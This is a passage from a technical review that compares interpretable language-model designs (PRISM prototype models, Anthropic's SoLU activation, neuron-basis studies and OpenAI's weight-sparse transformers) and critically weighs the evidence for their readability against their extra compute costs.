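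The labels are also approximate. Yordanov and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the separation of themes in the texts that activated each prototype most strongly. The average rating was 6.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from the LLaMA-style model and 3.2 for random sentences. GPT-5.1 also found an average of 3.9 unrelated themes per prototype.

Yordanov and colleagues blocked individual channels to test whether the labels correspond to real effects. Blocking the "women" channel reduced the probability of the word "women" by 16.6% in one sentence, from 3.2% to about 2.7%. Across five sentences the average reduction was 3.1%, and in two of them the probability rose. Blocking the New Zealand channel reduced the probability of "Zealand" by 10% on average. Overall perplexity barely changed in either case. The researchers see these results as evidence of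 precise control, but the results also show that the rest of the network can usually predict the word without the channel named after it.

Yordanov and colleagues also tested small changes to a sentence, such as a typing error or a synonym. They processed the changed sentence but forced its tokens to use the same channels as the original. If the choice of channels explained the model's response to the change, this should have brought its predictions back towards the original ones. The difference between the predictions fell by about a fifth for punctuation changes and about a tenth for typing errors, but hardly moved for the other five kinds of change. The paper concludes that prototypes "actively mediate robustness", which is a stronger claim than these results support.

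Training can also make the model rely less on its prototypes. Each layer multiplies the output of its channels by a learned number that starts at 1. In an early version, this number fell to 0.26 in the first layer, so the channels there contributed little. Several design changes kept it at 0.67, most importantly letting tokens combine information with their close neighbours before writing.

### PRISM: prototypes at the output

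*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) returns to the idea of learning from examples. Its design, PRISM, from Harvard and Guide Labs, leaves the transformer intact and adds prototypes only at the end, where the model turns its internal state into a score for every possible next token.

Call this final state z. PRISM compares z with a bank of prototypes, in most runs 8,192 of them, and keeps up to 256 of the most similar. It multiplies each by its similarity and adds them up to form an approximation of z. The difference between z and this approximation is the residual, r. An output matrix W then converts both parts into token scores:

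scores = W·r + Σ aᵢ·W·pᵢ

where pᵢ is a prototype and aᵢ is its similarity to z. Each prototype thus raises the scores of certain tokens by an amount that a user can read off. In a children's story where something broken "can be fixed with a little", one prototype supports "bit", another "help" and a third "love" or "effort". The user can also look up passages from the training data that activate the same prototype.

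PRISM's prototype layer doesn't restrict what the model can compute. The residual r is defined as whatever the prototypes don't capture, so the two parts always add up to W·z, the output of an ordinary transformer with the same weights. Only three extra training losses constrain the model. The first penalises a large residual, the second pulls each prototype towards a real token state in the training data, and the third pulls each token state towards a prototype. Without these losses, PRISM would trivially match its baseline.

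PRISM's prototypes are also tied less closely to individual training examples than ProtoPNet's. Ley and colleagues don't replace them with actual examples, because the same context can have many plausible continuations. Each prototype is instead the centre of a cluster of similar contexts.

### PRISM's gap at each size

Ley and colleagues trained PRISM and GPT-style baselines on 10 billion tokens each, with the same backbone, optimiser and schedule. They measured perplexity and average accuracy on seven multiple-choice or yes-no benchmarks. The first four rows of the table use FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and the last uses Nemotron-CC text with added code and scientific data.

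| Model size and corpus | GPT perplexity | PRISM perplexity | Gap as share of loss | GPT's lead in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, FineWeb-Edu | 21.45 | 23.56 | 3.1% | 1.3 |
| 350M, FineWeb-Edu | 17.83 | 20.22 | 4.4% | 1.3 |
| 760M, FineWeb-Edu | 16.18 | 18.38 | 4.6% | 2.1 |
| 1.6B, FineWeb-Edu | 15.24 | 15.96 | 1.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.6B, Nemotron-CC | 15.50 | 17.90 | 5.3% | 2.4 |

The table doesn't show a usable trend. The gap widens over the first three sizes and then appears to close at 1.6 billion parameters, but Ley and colleagues changed the settings for that run. They used 16,384 prototypes with 32 active, and halved the weight of the two losses that tie prototypes to training data. In their experiments on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, weaker versions of these losses gave slightly better predictions. The improvement at 1.6 billion may therefore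 come from a looser constraint. The Nemotron run, at the same model size, has the widest gap in the table, which is further evidence against a shrinking gap.

Ley and colleagues summarise these results by saying that PRISM surpasses its baselines or stays within 2.5 percentage points of their accuracy. That margin is generous, because going from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters raised the GPT models' average accuracy by only 4.7 points. A deficit of 2.5 points is more than half the gain from making the model 13 times larger.

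Two comparisons show more directly how much extra compute PRISM needs. PRISM with 760 million parameters did worse than GPT with 350 million in both perplexity and accuracy after training on the same number of tokens, so at that size the extra losses more than double the compute needed to match GPT. On Nemotron-CC, the 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM needed 40 to 50 billion tokens to reach the perplexity that GPT reached with 10 billion, or four to five times as many. This could be an overestimate if the figures come from successive points in one long run, because perplexity usually improves late in a run as the learning rate falls. On FineWeb-Edu, PRISM with the looser settings had already passed GPT's 10-billion-token result when it reached 20 billion tokens, so the factor there is below two.

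At the largest size, the layer itself adds only 1.7% to the parameters and slows training by about 3%. Nearly all of the disadvantage comes from the extra losses' effect on the model's predictions.

### Removing the prototypes or the residual

The residual could in principle make the whole prediction, so Ley and colleagues separately removed the prototypes and the residual from a model with 124 million parameters trained on TinyStories. The full model's loss was 1.25 nats. Removing the prototypes raised it by 8.1 nats, which leaves the model almost useless, and removing the residual raised it by 0.64. The prototypes therefore contribute most of the prediction in this model, but the residual also matters, since an increase of 0.64 nats nearly doubles the perplexity. A model trained without a residual from the start might do better than one that has it removed after training.

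The balance depends on how many prototypes are active. With 64 instead of 16, removing the residual raised the loss by only 0.20 nats, but each prediction had four times as many prototypes to read.

Ley and colleagues report this removal test only for the TinyStories models. For the larger ones they report that the residual is small, but a small residual could still decide between two likely words, so its size doesn't measure how much the predictions depend on it. Web text is also much more varied than children's stories, so the result may not carry over. The same question applies to Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which also has a residual channel.

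Another experiment shows that the prototypes in the 1.6-billion-parameter model do affect its output. Ley and colleagues strongly suppressed 86 prototypes that favour sexual vocabulary. On a scale from 0 to 2, a language model's average rating of sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15, while its rating of writing quality stayed at 1.0. The prototypes are therefore useful for controlling what the model writes, whatever the residual contributes.

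The prototypes explain only the last step, however. In the largest model, 48 ordinary transformer layers produce z before any prototype is used, and those layers are as hard to read as the baseline's. Training with prototypes does affect the later layers, where tokens that will activate the same prototypes have more similar internal states than in a dense model. Ley and colleagues suggest placing prototypes inside the layers as well. That would constrain much more of the computation, and measurements so far don't indicate how much it would reduce performance.

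## Anthropic's activation function for readable neurons

PRISM adds readable parts only at the end of a language model. In 2022, the AI company Anthropic changed every layer, replacing the function that turns a neuron's input into its output (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, *Softmax Linear Units*). It tested the change on models of up to 50 billion parameters, about six times the size of Steerling-8B. The changed models predicted text as well as ordinary ones at every size, but only with an extra step that may hide part of the computation. The neurons in the largest model were also hardly more readable than those in the ordinary model it was compared with.

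### How the function works

Between its attention steps, a transformer has blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. The neurons in this section are the units in the middle of an MLP. Each neuron computes x, a weighted sum of its inputs, and applies an activation function to it. A common activation function, GeLU, is close to x × sigmoid(1.7x). It leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and brings large negative values close to zero.

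Superposition would explain why many neurons in language models are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things.

The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax. The output of neuron i is

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / Σ e^(xⱼ)

where the sum runs over all neurons in the block. Each neuron's value is therefore multiplied by its share of a total, and neurons with large values suppress the others. If four neurons have the values (4, 1, 4, 1), SoLU turns them into about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02).

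SoLU penalises features that are spread across neurons. The vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same length, but the first puts a feature on one neuron and the second spreads it across four. SoLU turns them into (1.42, 0, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The concentrated feature keeps 71% of its strength, while the spread feature keeps only 25%, so training should favour giving an important feature its own neuron.

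### Results up to 50 billion parameters

Elhage and colleagues trained SoLU models and baselines with the same settings, at sizes from one layer and 10 million parameters to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, each roughly four times the last. They expressed each difference in loss as a difference in model size. Every SoLU model performed like a baseline 0.95 to 1.05 times its size, and the factor for the largest was 1.01. Most losses differed by at most about 0.01 nats. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%. On seven other tests, the two types of model did about equally well overall, though SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia.

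This is much stronger evidence of equal loss than the results for prototype models. The parameter counts span a factor of 5,000, the only deliberate difference between the models is the one under study, and the gap shows no sign of growing.

To measure readability, some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model, across five model sizes, without knowing whether a neuron came from a SoLU model or a baseline. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages that activated it strongly and had one or two minutes to find a single rule or category that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

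In the models with 1 to 40 layers, Elhage and colleagues judged about 60% of SoLU neurons readable, against about 35% in the baselines. At 64 layers the figures were 42% and 33%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. The drop from 60% to 42% is less likely to be chance. They still saw a strong gain at 12 billion parameters, so most of that gain disappeared within a fourfold increase in size.

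"Softmax Linear Units" suggests that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater can't recognise in two minutes. Alternatively, something about training very deep models may weaken SoLU's effect. Either way, a forecast based on loss alone would have missed the shrinking interpretability benefit, because the loss stayed equal.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they first seemed. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues warn that passages that strongly activate a neuron show only what it responds to when it fires strongly. The same neuron may respond to unrelated things when it fires weakly, especially if the design favors strong activations that look easy to interpret.

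### What normalisation lets through

SoLU needed further changes to achieve these losses. Without them, SoLU models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the penalty grew with scale. At the upper end, a SoLU model would need twice as many parameters to match an ordinary model's performance.

Elhage and colleagues removed the penalty by adding a layer normalisation directly after SoLU. This operation subtracts the average of the block's activations from each one and divides the results by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the activations by the same positive number therefore has no effect on the output. Since softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, the normalisation cancels that division:

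LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × e^x)

A block of eight neurons illustrates the consequence. Suppose one feature sets a single neuron to 4, another sets four neurons to 1 each, and all other neurons are at zero.

| Feature | Active neurons after SoLU | Active neurons after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| On one neuron | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Spread over four neurons | 0.18 each | 1.0 each |

After SoLU, the single neuron's activation is about 19 times as large as each of the spread feature's activations. Normalisation reduces this ratio to less than three and gives the two patterns the same overall strength. The spread feature reaches the next layer exactly as it would have if SoLU had not shrunk it.

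The raters saw only the strongest activations, taken before the normalisation. They could therefore judge a neuron readable even if the model also used it, at low activations, for features they never saw. Those features still contribute to the loss, so a model can match its baseline's loss while still using superposition. In that case, the small activations act as a bypass, much like PRISM's residual.

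Elhage and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. At low activations, unrelated examples were much more common after normalisation than before. The test was informal and the researcher wasn't blinded, but the effect was large. A strong single-neuron feature still dominates when present, so the spread features probably matter most when there isn't one.

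They also treat the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence that language models benefit from superposition, but there is another possible explanation. In the example with the values (4, 1, 4, 1), SoLU halves both large activations even if each belongs to a separate, perfectly readable feature. A model that relies on many such neurons at once would perform worse with SoLU even without superposition, and normalisation could help it too.

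### Sparse autoencoders and the return to neurons

Anthropic's researchers next left the model unconstrained and looked for features after training. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many readable features from a one-layer transformer. Hume and Chris Olah worked on both this paper and SoLU.

This approach doesn't affect the original model's performance, but the extracted features don't reproduce everything the model does. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the shortfall by replacing the activity at one point in a language model with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The model then usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda, who had worked on SoLU, agreed with the general point but replied that it is hard to find the right scaling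 curve for converting prediction quality into compute.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the opposite view. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share.

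InceptionV1's last layer had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same training data, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to read. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had a neuron for each kind.

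For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. When positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Much of the difference comes from what counts as one job. Cammarata describes neurons that gain related uses during training, such as one that detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on how one groups such uses and how many weak activations one includes.

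Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of removing weak activations from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some groups of neurons (the "experts") for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest, but with Guide Labs' exponent of −0.060, it is equivalent to training with about 1.6 times less compute, so the weak activations contribute something.

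Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. From the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test is fairly easy because the other passages were random text, which seldom contains what a given neuron responds to. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these for the real ones undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. They acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

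Anthropic published related results two weeks later. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely.

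Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal state into concepts. The lens averages the effects of small changes in that state over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add a lot of noise to the average, so the readings aren't always reliable. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts.

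### Whether ordinary models need a constraint

If these findings hold, a constraint like SoLU can't make neurons much more readable than they already are. SoLU raised the share of readable neurons from about 35% to 60%, while Cammarata estimates 90% for an unconstrained model. But these figures aren't comparable, because SoLU's raters had two minutes and needed one rule for most strong activations, while Cammarata had better tools and accepts families of related uses. Shone and Dunlap's 1% is lower partly because it counts only unrelated concepts that a neuron contributes at the same time. By that standard, the "John" neuron doesn't count as mixing concepts, even though someone who knows only that it fired can't tell whether the text is about hacking or the Bible.

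Other researchers were sceptical of Cammarata's essay, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that it isn't a full solution and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

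Researchers also don't know how far the results extend beyond the models and texts they have tested. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading AI companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures, though some of the work probably transfers. Researchers study a model's internals largely to anticipate bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a description that fits a neuron's activations on ordinary text may fail.

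The most relevant objection for scaling is that larger ordinary dense models need more neurons per token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary dense models. Across the four families, the results imply that a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 1.8 to 4.5 times as many neurons per token.

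The same study qualifies Goodfire's figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but they kept every neuron in another expert, which runs for every token. With that expert included, they kept about 18% of the model's active neurons.

Even if every neuron has one clear job, nobody can read hundreds of thousands of them for each token. Elhage and colleagues similarly wrote in 2022 that labelling all of a model's neurons would not by itself explain the whole model. The information that passes between layers may also be less readable than the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition occurs mainly in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, because the need to save space is greatest there.

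Individual neurons may still be useful without a complete explanation. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose, and steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to decompose models completely, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

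The 2026 findings therefore weaken the case for constraints that only make single neurons easier to label. They are less relevant to constraints that reduce how many parts and connections a person has to follow, as OpenAI's sparse weights are meant to do.

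## OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models with nearly all their weights set to zero, so that people would have fewer connections to trace. Some of the mechanisms they found are small enough to draw on a whiteboard. But the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and the team doesn't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

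### Training with few weights

The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most have 8 layers and were trained on Python code written by other OpenAI models. After each training step, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

Training begins with a dense model, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models also keep only the largest quarter of activations at several points in each layer.

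A limit on weights discourages superposition because spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections. If 50 neurons share a concept, the model needs at least 50 weights to write it and 50 more to read it. Giving the concept its own neuron takes fewer weights. By contrast, *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits only activations, so few neurons fire for each token but their connections remain dense.

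One part of OpenAI's models isn't sparse: a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, about 4.2 million entries, that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. The table bypasses the sparse layers, but this is fairly harmless because anyone can look up what an entry does. It lowers the loss and means the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs.

### Pruning a model to a circuit

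Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, which they call a circuit. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons or attention channels, and edges, the nonzero weights that connect them. The search gives each node an on-off switch and adjusts the switches to minimise

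task loss + c × number of nodes switched on

where c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The model's own weights don't change.

Gao and colleagues switched a node off by fixing its activation at its average over the training text, a method called mean ablation. The node then carries no information about the current input, but the rest of the network still receives a typical value from it. As a check, they also ablated only the circuit, and the model could no longer do the task.

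The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. At the opening quotation mark, one channel of the residual stream signals a single quote and another signals a double quote.
2. Two neurons in the first layer combine these signals. One detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the other indicates which kind it is.
3. Near the end of the network, an attention head at the current token uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
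4. The copied signal raises the score of the matching closing mark.

One channel in this circuit also behaves as expected on ordinary training text. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this example because it is unusually clear.

A harder task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages a signal over the preceding text to estimate how deeply the brackets are nested. This explanation implies that a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction, and the model made that mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is stronger evidence for the explanation than a plausible diagram. However, the explanation is incomplete, because it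 covers 283 edges and leaves out another 1,217 in less important parts of the circuit.

### Which kind of scale helps

At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models are about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model. The comparison lets compute vary, so it is evidence about readability and doesn't show that the sparse design performs as well with the same compute.

Gao and colleagues also plotted loss against average circuit size for many models. Setting more weights to zero without widening the model makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both interpretability and capability. A wider model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so more concepts can have their own neurons.

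Training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. This matters for extrapolation because developers usually increase both model size and the amount of training text, and the favourable trend comes only from increasing model size.

Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than the 124 million parameters of the smallest GPT-2. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed this as an unsolved problem.

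Circuit size is also an imperfect measure, because a model could have tiny circuits for 20 simple tasks while the rest of its computation remains obscure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that compact circuits don't fully capture what people mean by interpretability, and that some concepts in harder tasks are still spread over several nodes.

### Where the cost comes from

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much training compute as dense models of similar capability, a far larger multiple than for any other language model discussed so far. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so the multiple equals about three to four years of growth. If the same multiple applied to Grok 4, training a sparse counterpart would take 5 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOPs, and running it would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as running Grok 4.

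Much of this comes from hardware. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in all its other units. The fast units work on blocks of up to 128 by 256 numbers. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of the largest size contains about 33 nonzero weights among 32,768, and the chip multiplies the zeros too.

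The slower units can skip the zeros. If they do a thousandth of the multiplications at about a sixteenth of the speed, a layer would ideally take about a sixtieth of the time. The real gain is smaller because fetching scattered weights from memory is slow. Gao and colleagues found that the slower units finish sooner when fewer than 1% of weights are nonzero.

Training is harder to speed up than this suggests. Each layer needs three large matrix multiplications per training step: one to compute its output, one to pass the error signal back to earlier layers, and one to work out how each weight should change. Only the first two involve the sparse weights. The third multiplies two dense matrices and produces an update for every weight, including those at zero, because these updates determine which weights become nonzero again. If all three take equally long, eliminating the first two would make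 training only three times faster.

Gao and colleagues think better methods could further reduce the compute and memory that training needs. It may be possible to approximate the third multiplication or spread it over many steps. Many neurons in the current models die, meaning they stop contributing, and preventing this would make training more efficient. The optimiser, which turns errors into weight updates, stores extra numbers for every weight, including the zeros. Discarding most of these numbers saved memory but made training worse.

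Sparse models would keep some of their disadvantage even on a chip designed for them. A dense chip can load a block of numbers and use it in a regular pattern, but a sparse chip has to route each weight individually, and the wiring for this takes up space that could hold arithmetic units. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it impossible for this kind of sparse model to match the hardware efficiency of dense models.

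### Better with size but still out of reach

OpenAI says the results suggest that larger models can be both capable and interpretable, while Gao and colleagues say in the paper that training interpretable frontier models with their method will be infeasible. Both can be true because they involve different comparisons. A wide sparse model is better than a narrow sparse one, but a developer with a fixed budget would compare it with a dense model, which is far more capable for the same compute.

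Gao and colleagues don't break down the range of 100 to 1,000 by model size, so the range doesn't show whether the compute overhead rises or falls as models grow.

In a post with the same title as the paper, Leo Gao (2025) says it is unlikely that anyone will ever use the method to train frontier models directly. In another post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes the need to train a new model as a downside, but accepts it because the approach makes the circuits very clean.

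### Bridges and a GPT-3-level research model

Gao and colleagues propose two ways for sparse models to help people understand frontier models without replacing them.

One approach is to connect a sparse model to an existing dense model through "bridges", each of which translates the activations at a given layer of one model into activations for the other. The sparse model and the bridges are trained together, with three additional goals. First, the translations should be accurate in both directions. Second, when the dense model processes a text up to some layer and the sparse model takes over from there, the prediction should match the dense model's. Third, the prediction should also match when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

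A researcher can then change a readable node in the sparse model, translate the change to the dense model and see whether the dense model responds as expected. Gao and colleagues tested this on a pair of four-layer models. When they changed the node that represents the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. When they changed a node that helps predict whether a line of code should end in a colon, the dense model's prediction moved in the expected direction, but less sharply.

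A bridge lets a developer use the sparse model to interpret a dense model post hoc. The developer can deploy the efficient dense model but still has to train the expensive sparse one. To limit this cost, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

OpenAI's researchers also propose building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, the company's leading language model of 2020. If similar circuits appear in models of all sizes, sparse or dense, studying this series would show researchers what to look for in a frontier model. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs to train. A sparse equivalent needing 100 to 1,000 times as much compute would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, close to the largest known training runs. At present that would be very expensive for a research model, though more efficient training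 methods would reduce the compute needed.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit that performs a task may differ from the mechanism the full model uses. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained new sparse models on simple stories and tested them on three language tasks. The sparse models had clearly smaller circuits than a dense model on two of the tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

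Drori then tested whether pruning creates mechanisms instead of finding them. In one task, the correct answer was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male name. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The ordinary version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. Switching off the right combination of nodes can apparently produce behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

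Another test used sentences that mention two people and end with "him" or "her". Drori pruned a model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit could therefore succeed either by finding the right person or by finding the other one and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model was also right on 81% of sentences in which both people had the same gender, so it must usually have found the right person. Many of the pruned circuits were nearly always wrong on those sentences, which means they had solved the task in a way that the full model did not.

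Drori's evidence challenges the pruning method but doesn't show whether sparse training works. It applies less directly to OpenAI's circuits because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that using the average would have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which removed nodes take values from other texts. The 16-fold reduction in circuit size may therefore change under a better pruning method, and Drori recommends repeating the comparison with one.

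### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by examining single weights on text similar to each model's training data. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". It wrote the rules as code so that a program could test them.

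To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For the rule to pass, this had to recover at least 75% of the loss caused by removing the weight, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens, since a rule that is nearly always true would pass without explaining anything.

They tested OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's project, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose rules passed on new text.

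| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports only ranges that match the middle column, 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. The stricter test lowers every figure but greatly increases the sparse models' advantage. The rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on the language model used, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

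Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture, but the dense model has about 50 times as many nonzero weights, so each one tends to matter less and is harder to describe. The results show that single weights are a better unit of explanation in sparse models than in dense ones, but not that the dense model would be equally hard to understand in other units, such as groups of weights.

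Most of the sparse models' nonzero weights still have no reliable explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim include the zero weights when they write that the great majority of parameters in these models can be explained. They also note that their rules describe when a weight matters and not what it computes. However, the rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so some weights may have a simple explanation that the method can't express.

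The method can reveal distinctions that a neuron's label leaves out. In OpenAI's model, one neuron that seems simply to detect numbers has nine incoming weights, several of which respond to numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits.

### Making an existing model sparse

Other researchers have tried to avoid the cost of sparse training by starting from a finished dense model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices:

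W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few places and writes to a few others. A researcher can switch this unit off, as they would a neuron.

They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. The loss was 3.90 nats at first and fell to 3.44 after they adjusted the nonzero values. A model they trained with sparse weights from the start, also with 26.8 million nonzero weights, reached 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, while the sparse training used 2.9 billion, about 140 times as many. Those figures leave out GPT-2's original training, but a developer who already has a dense model doesn't have to repeat that step.

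Circuits in the converted model were about as small as in the sparsely trained one on two tasks. On two others, removing the sparsely trained model's circuit hardly affected its performance, so the search had not found the right parts. The converted model's circuits passed this test. However, only about two-thirds of the weights in this comparison were zero, compared with up to 99.9% in OpenAI's models, so the comparison doesn't show that conversion can produce circuits as simple as the one for closing strings. Yan and colleagues also applied conversion to a model with 27 billion parameters, but they replaced only one of its matrices, so errors could not build up across layers.

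In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) modified the attention throughout a 7-billion-parameter model. They left the weights dense and reduced the number of connections between tokens. Further training rewarded the model for using fewer connections as long as its loss stayed near a chosen target. The resulting model used 0.44% of the connections, and its circuits for specific tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges.

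The target for this model was 2.29 nats, compared with 2.25 before the change. Judging roughly by Guide Labs' exponent of −0.060, the increase is equivalent to training with about 1.3 times less compute. This penalty is small compared with that of OpenAI's models, but the method simplifies much less of the network. It leaves the MLPs dense, while OpenAI's design removes nearly all of their connections too.

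## Readable language models of GPT-2 size

Sparse weights multiply training compute by 100 to 1,000 in OpenAI's models. Three designs from 2026 use milder constraints and range from 29 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion). The ParityTransformer takes roughly 8 to 14 times as long to train as a dense model of similar loss. The Dual-Stream Transformer lets the developer choose how strict the constraint is. The third design is built from logical operations, and its benchmarks are too coarse to support the claim that it reaches parity.

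### Features computed from their numbers

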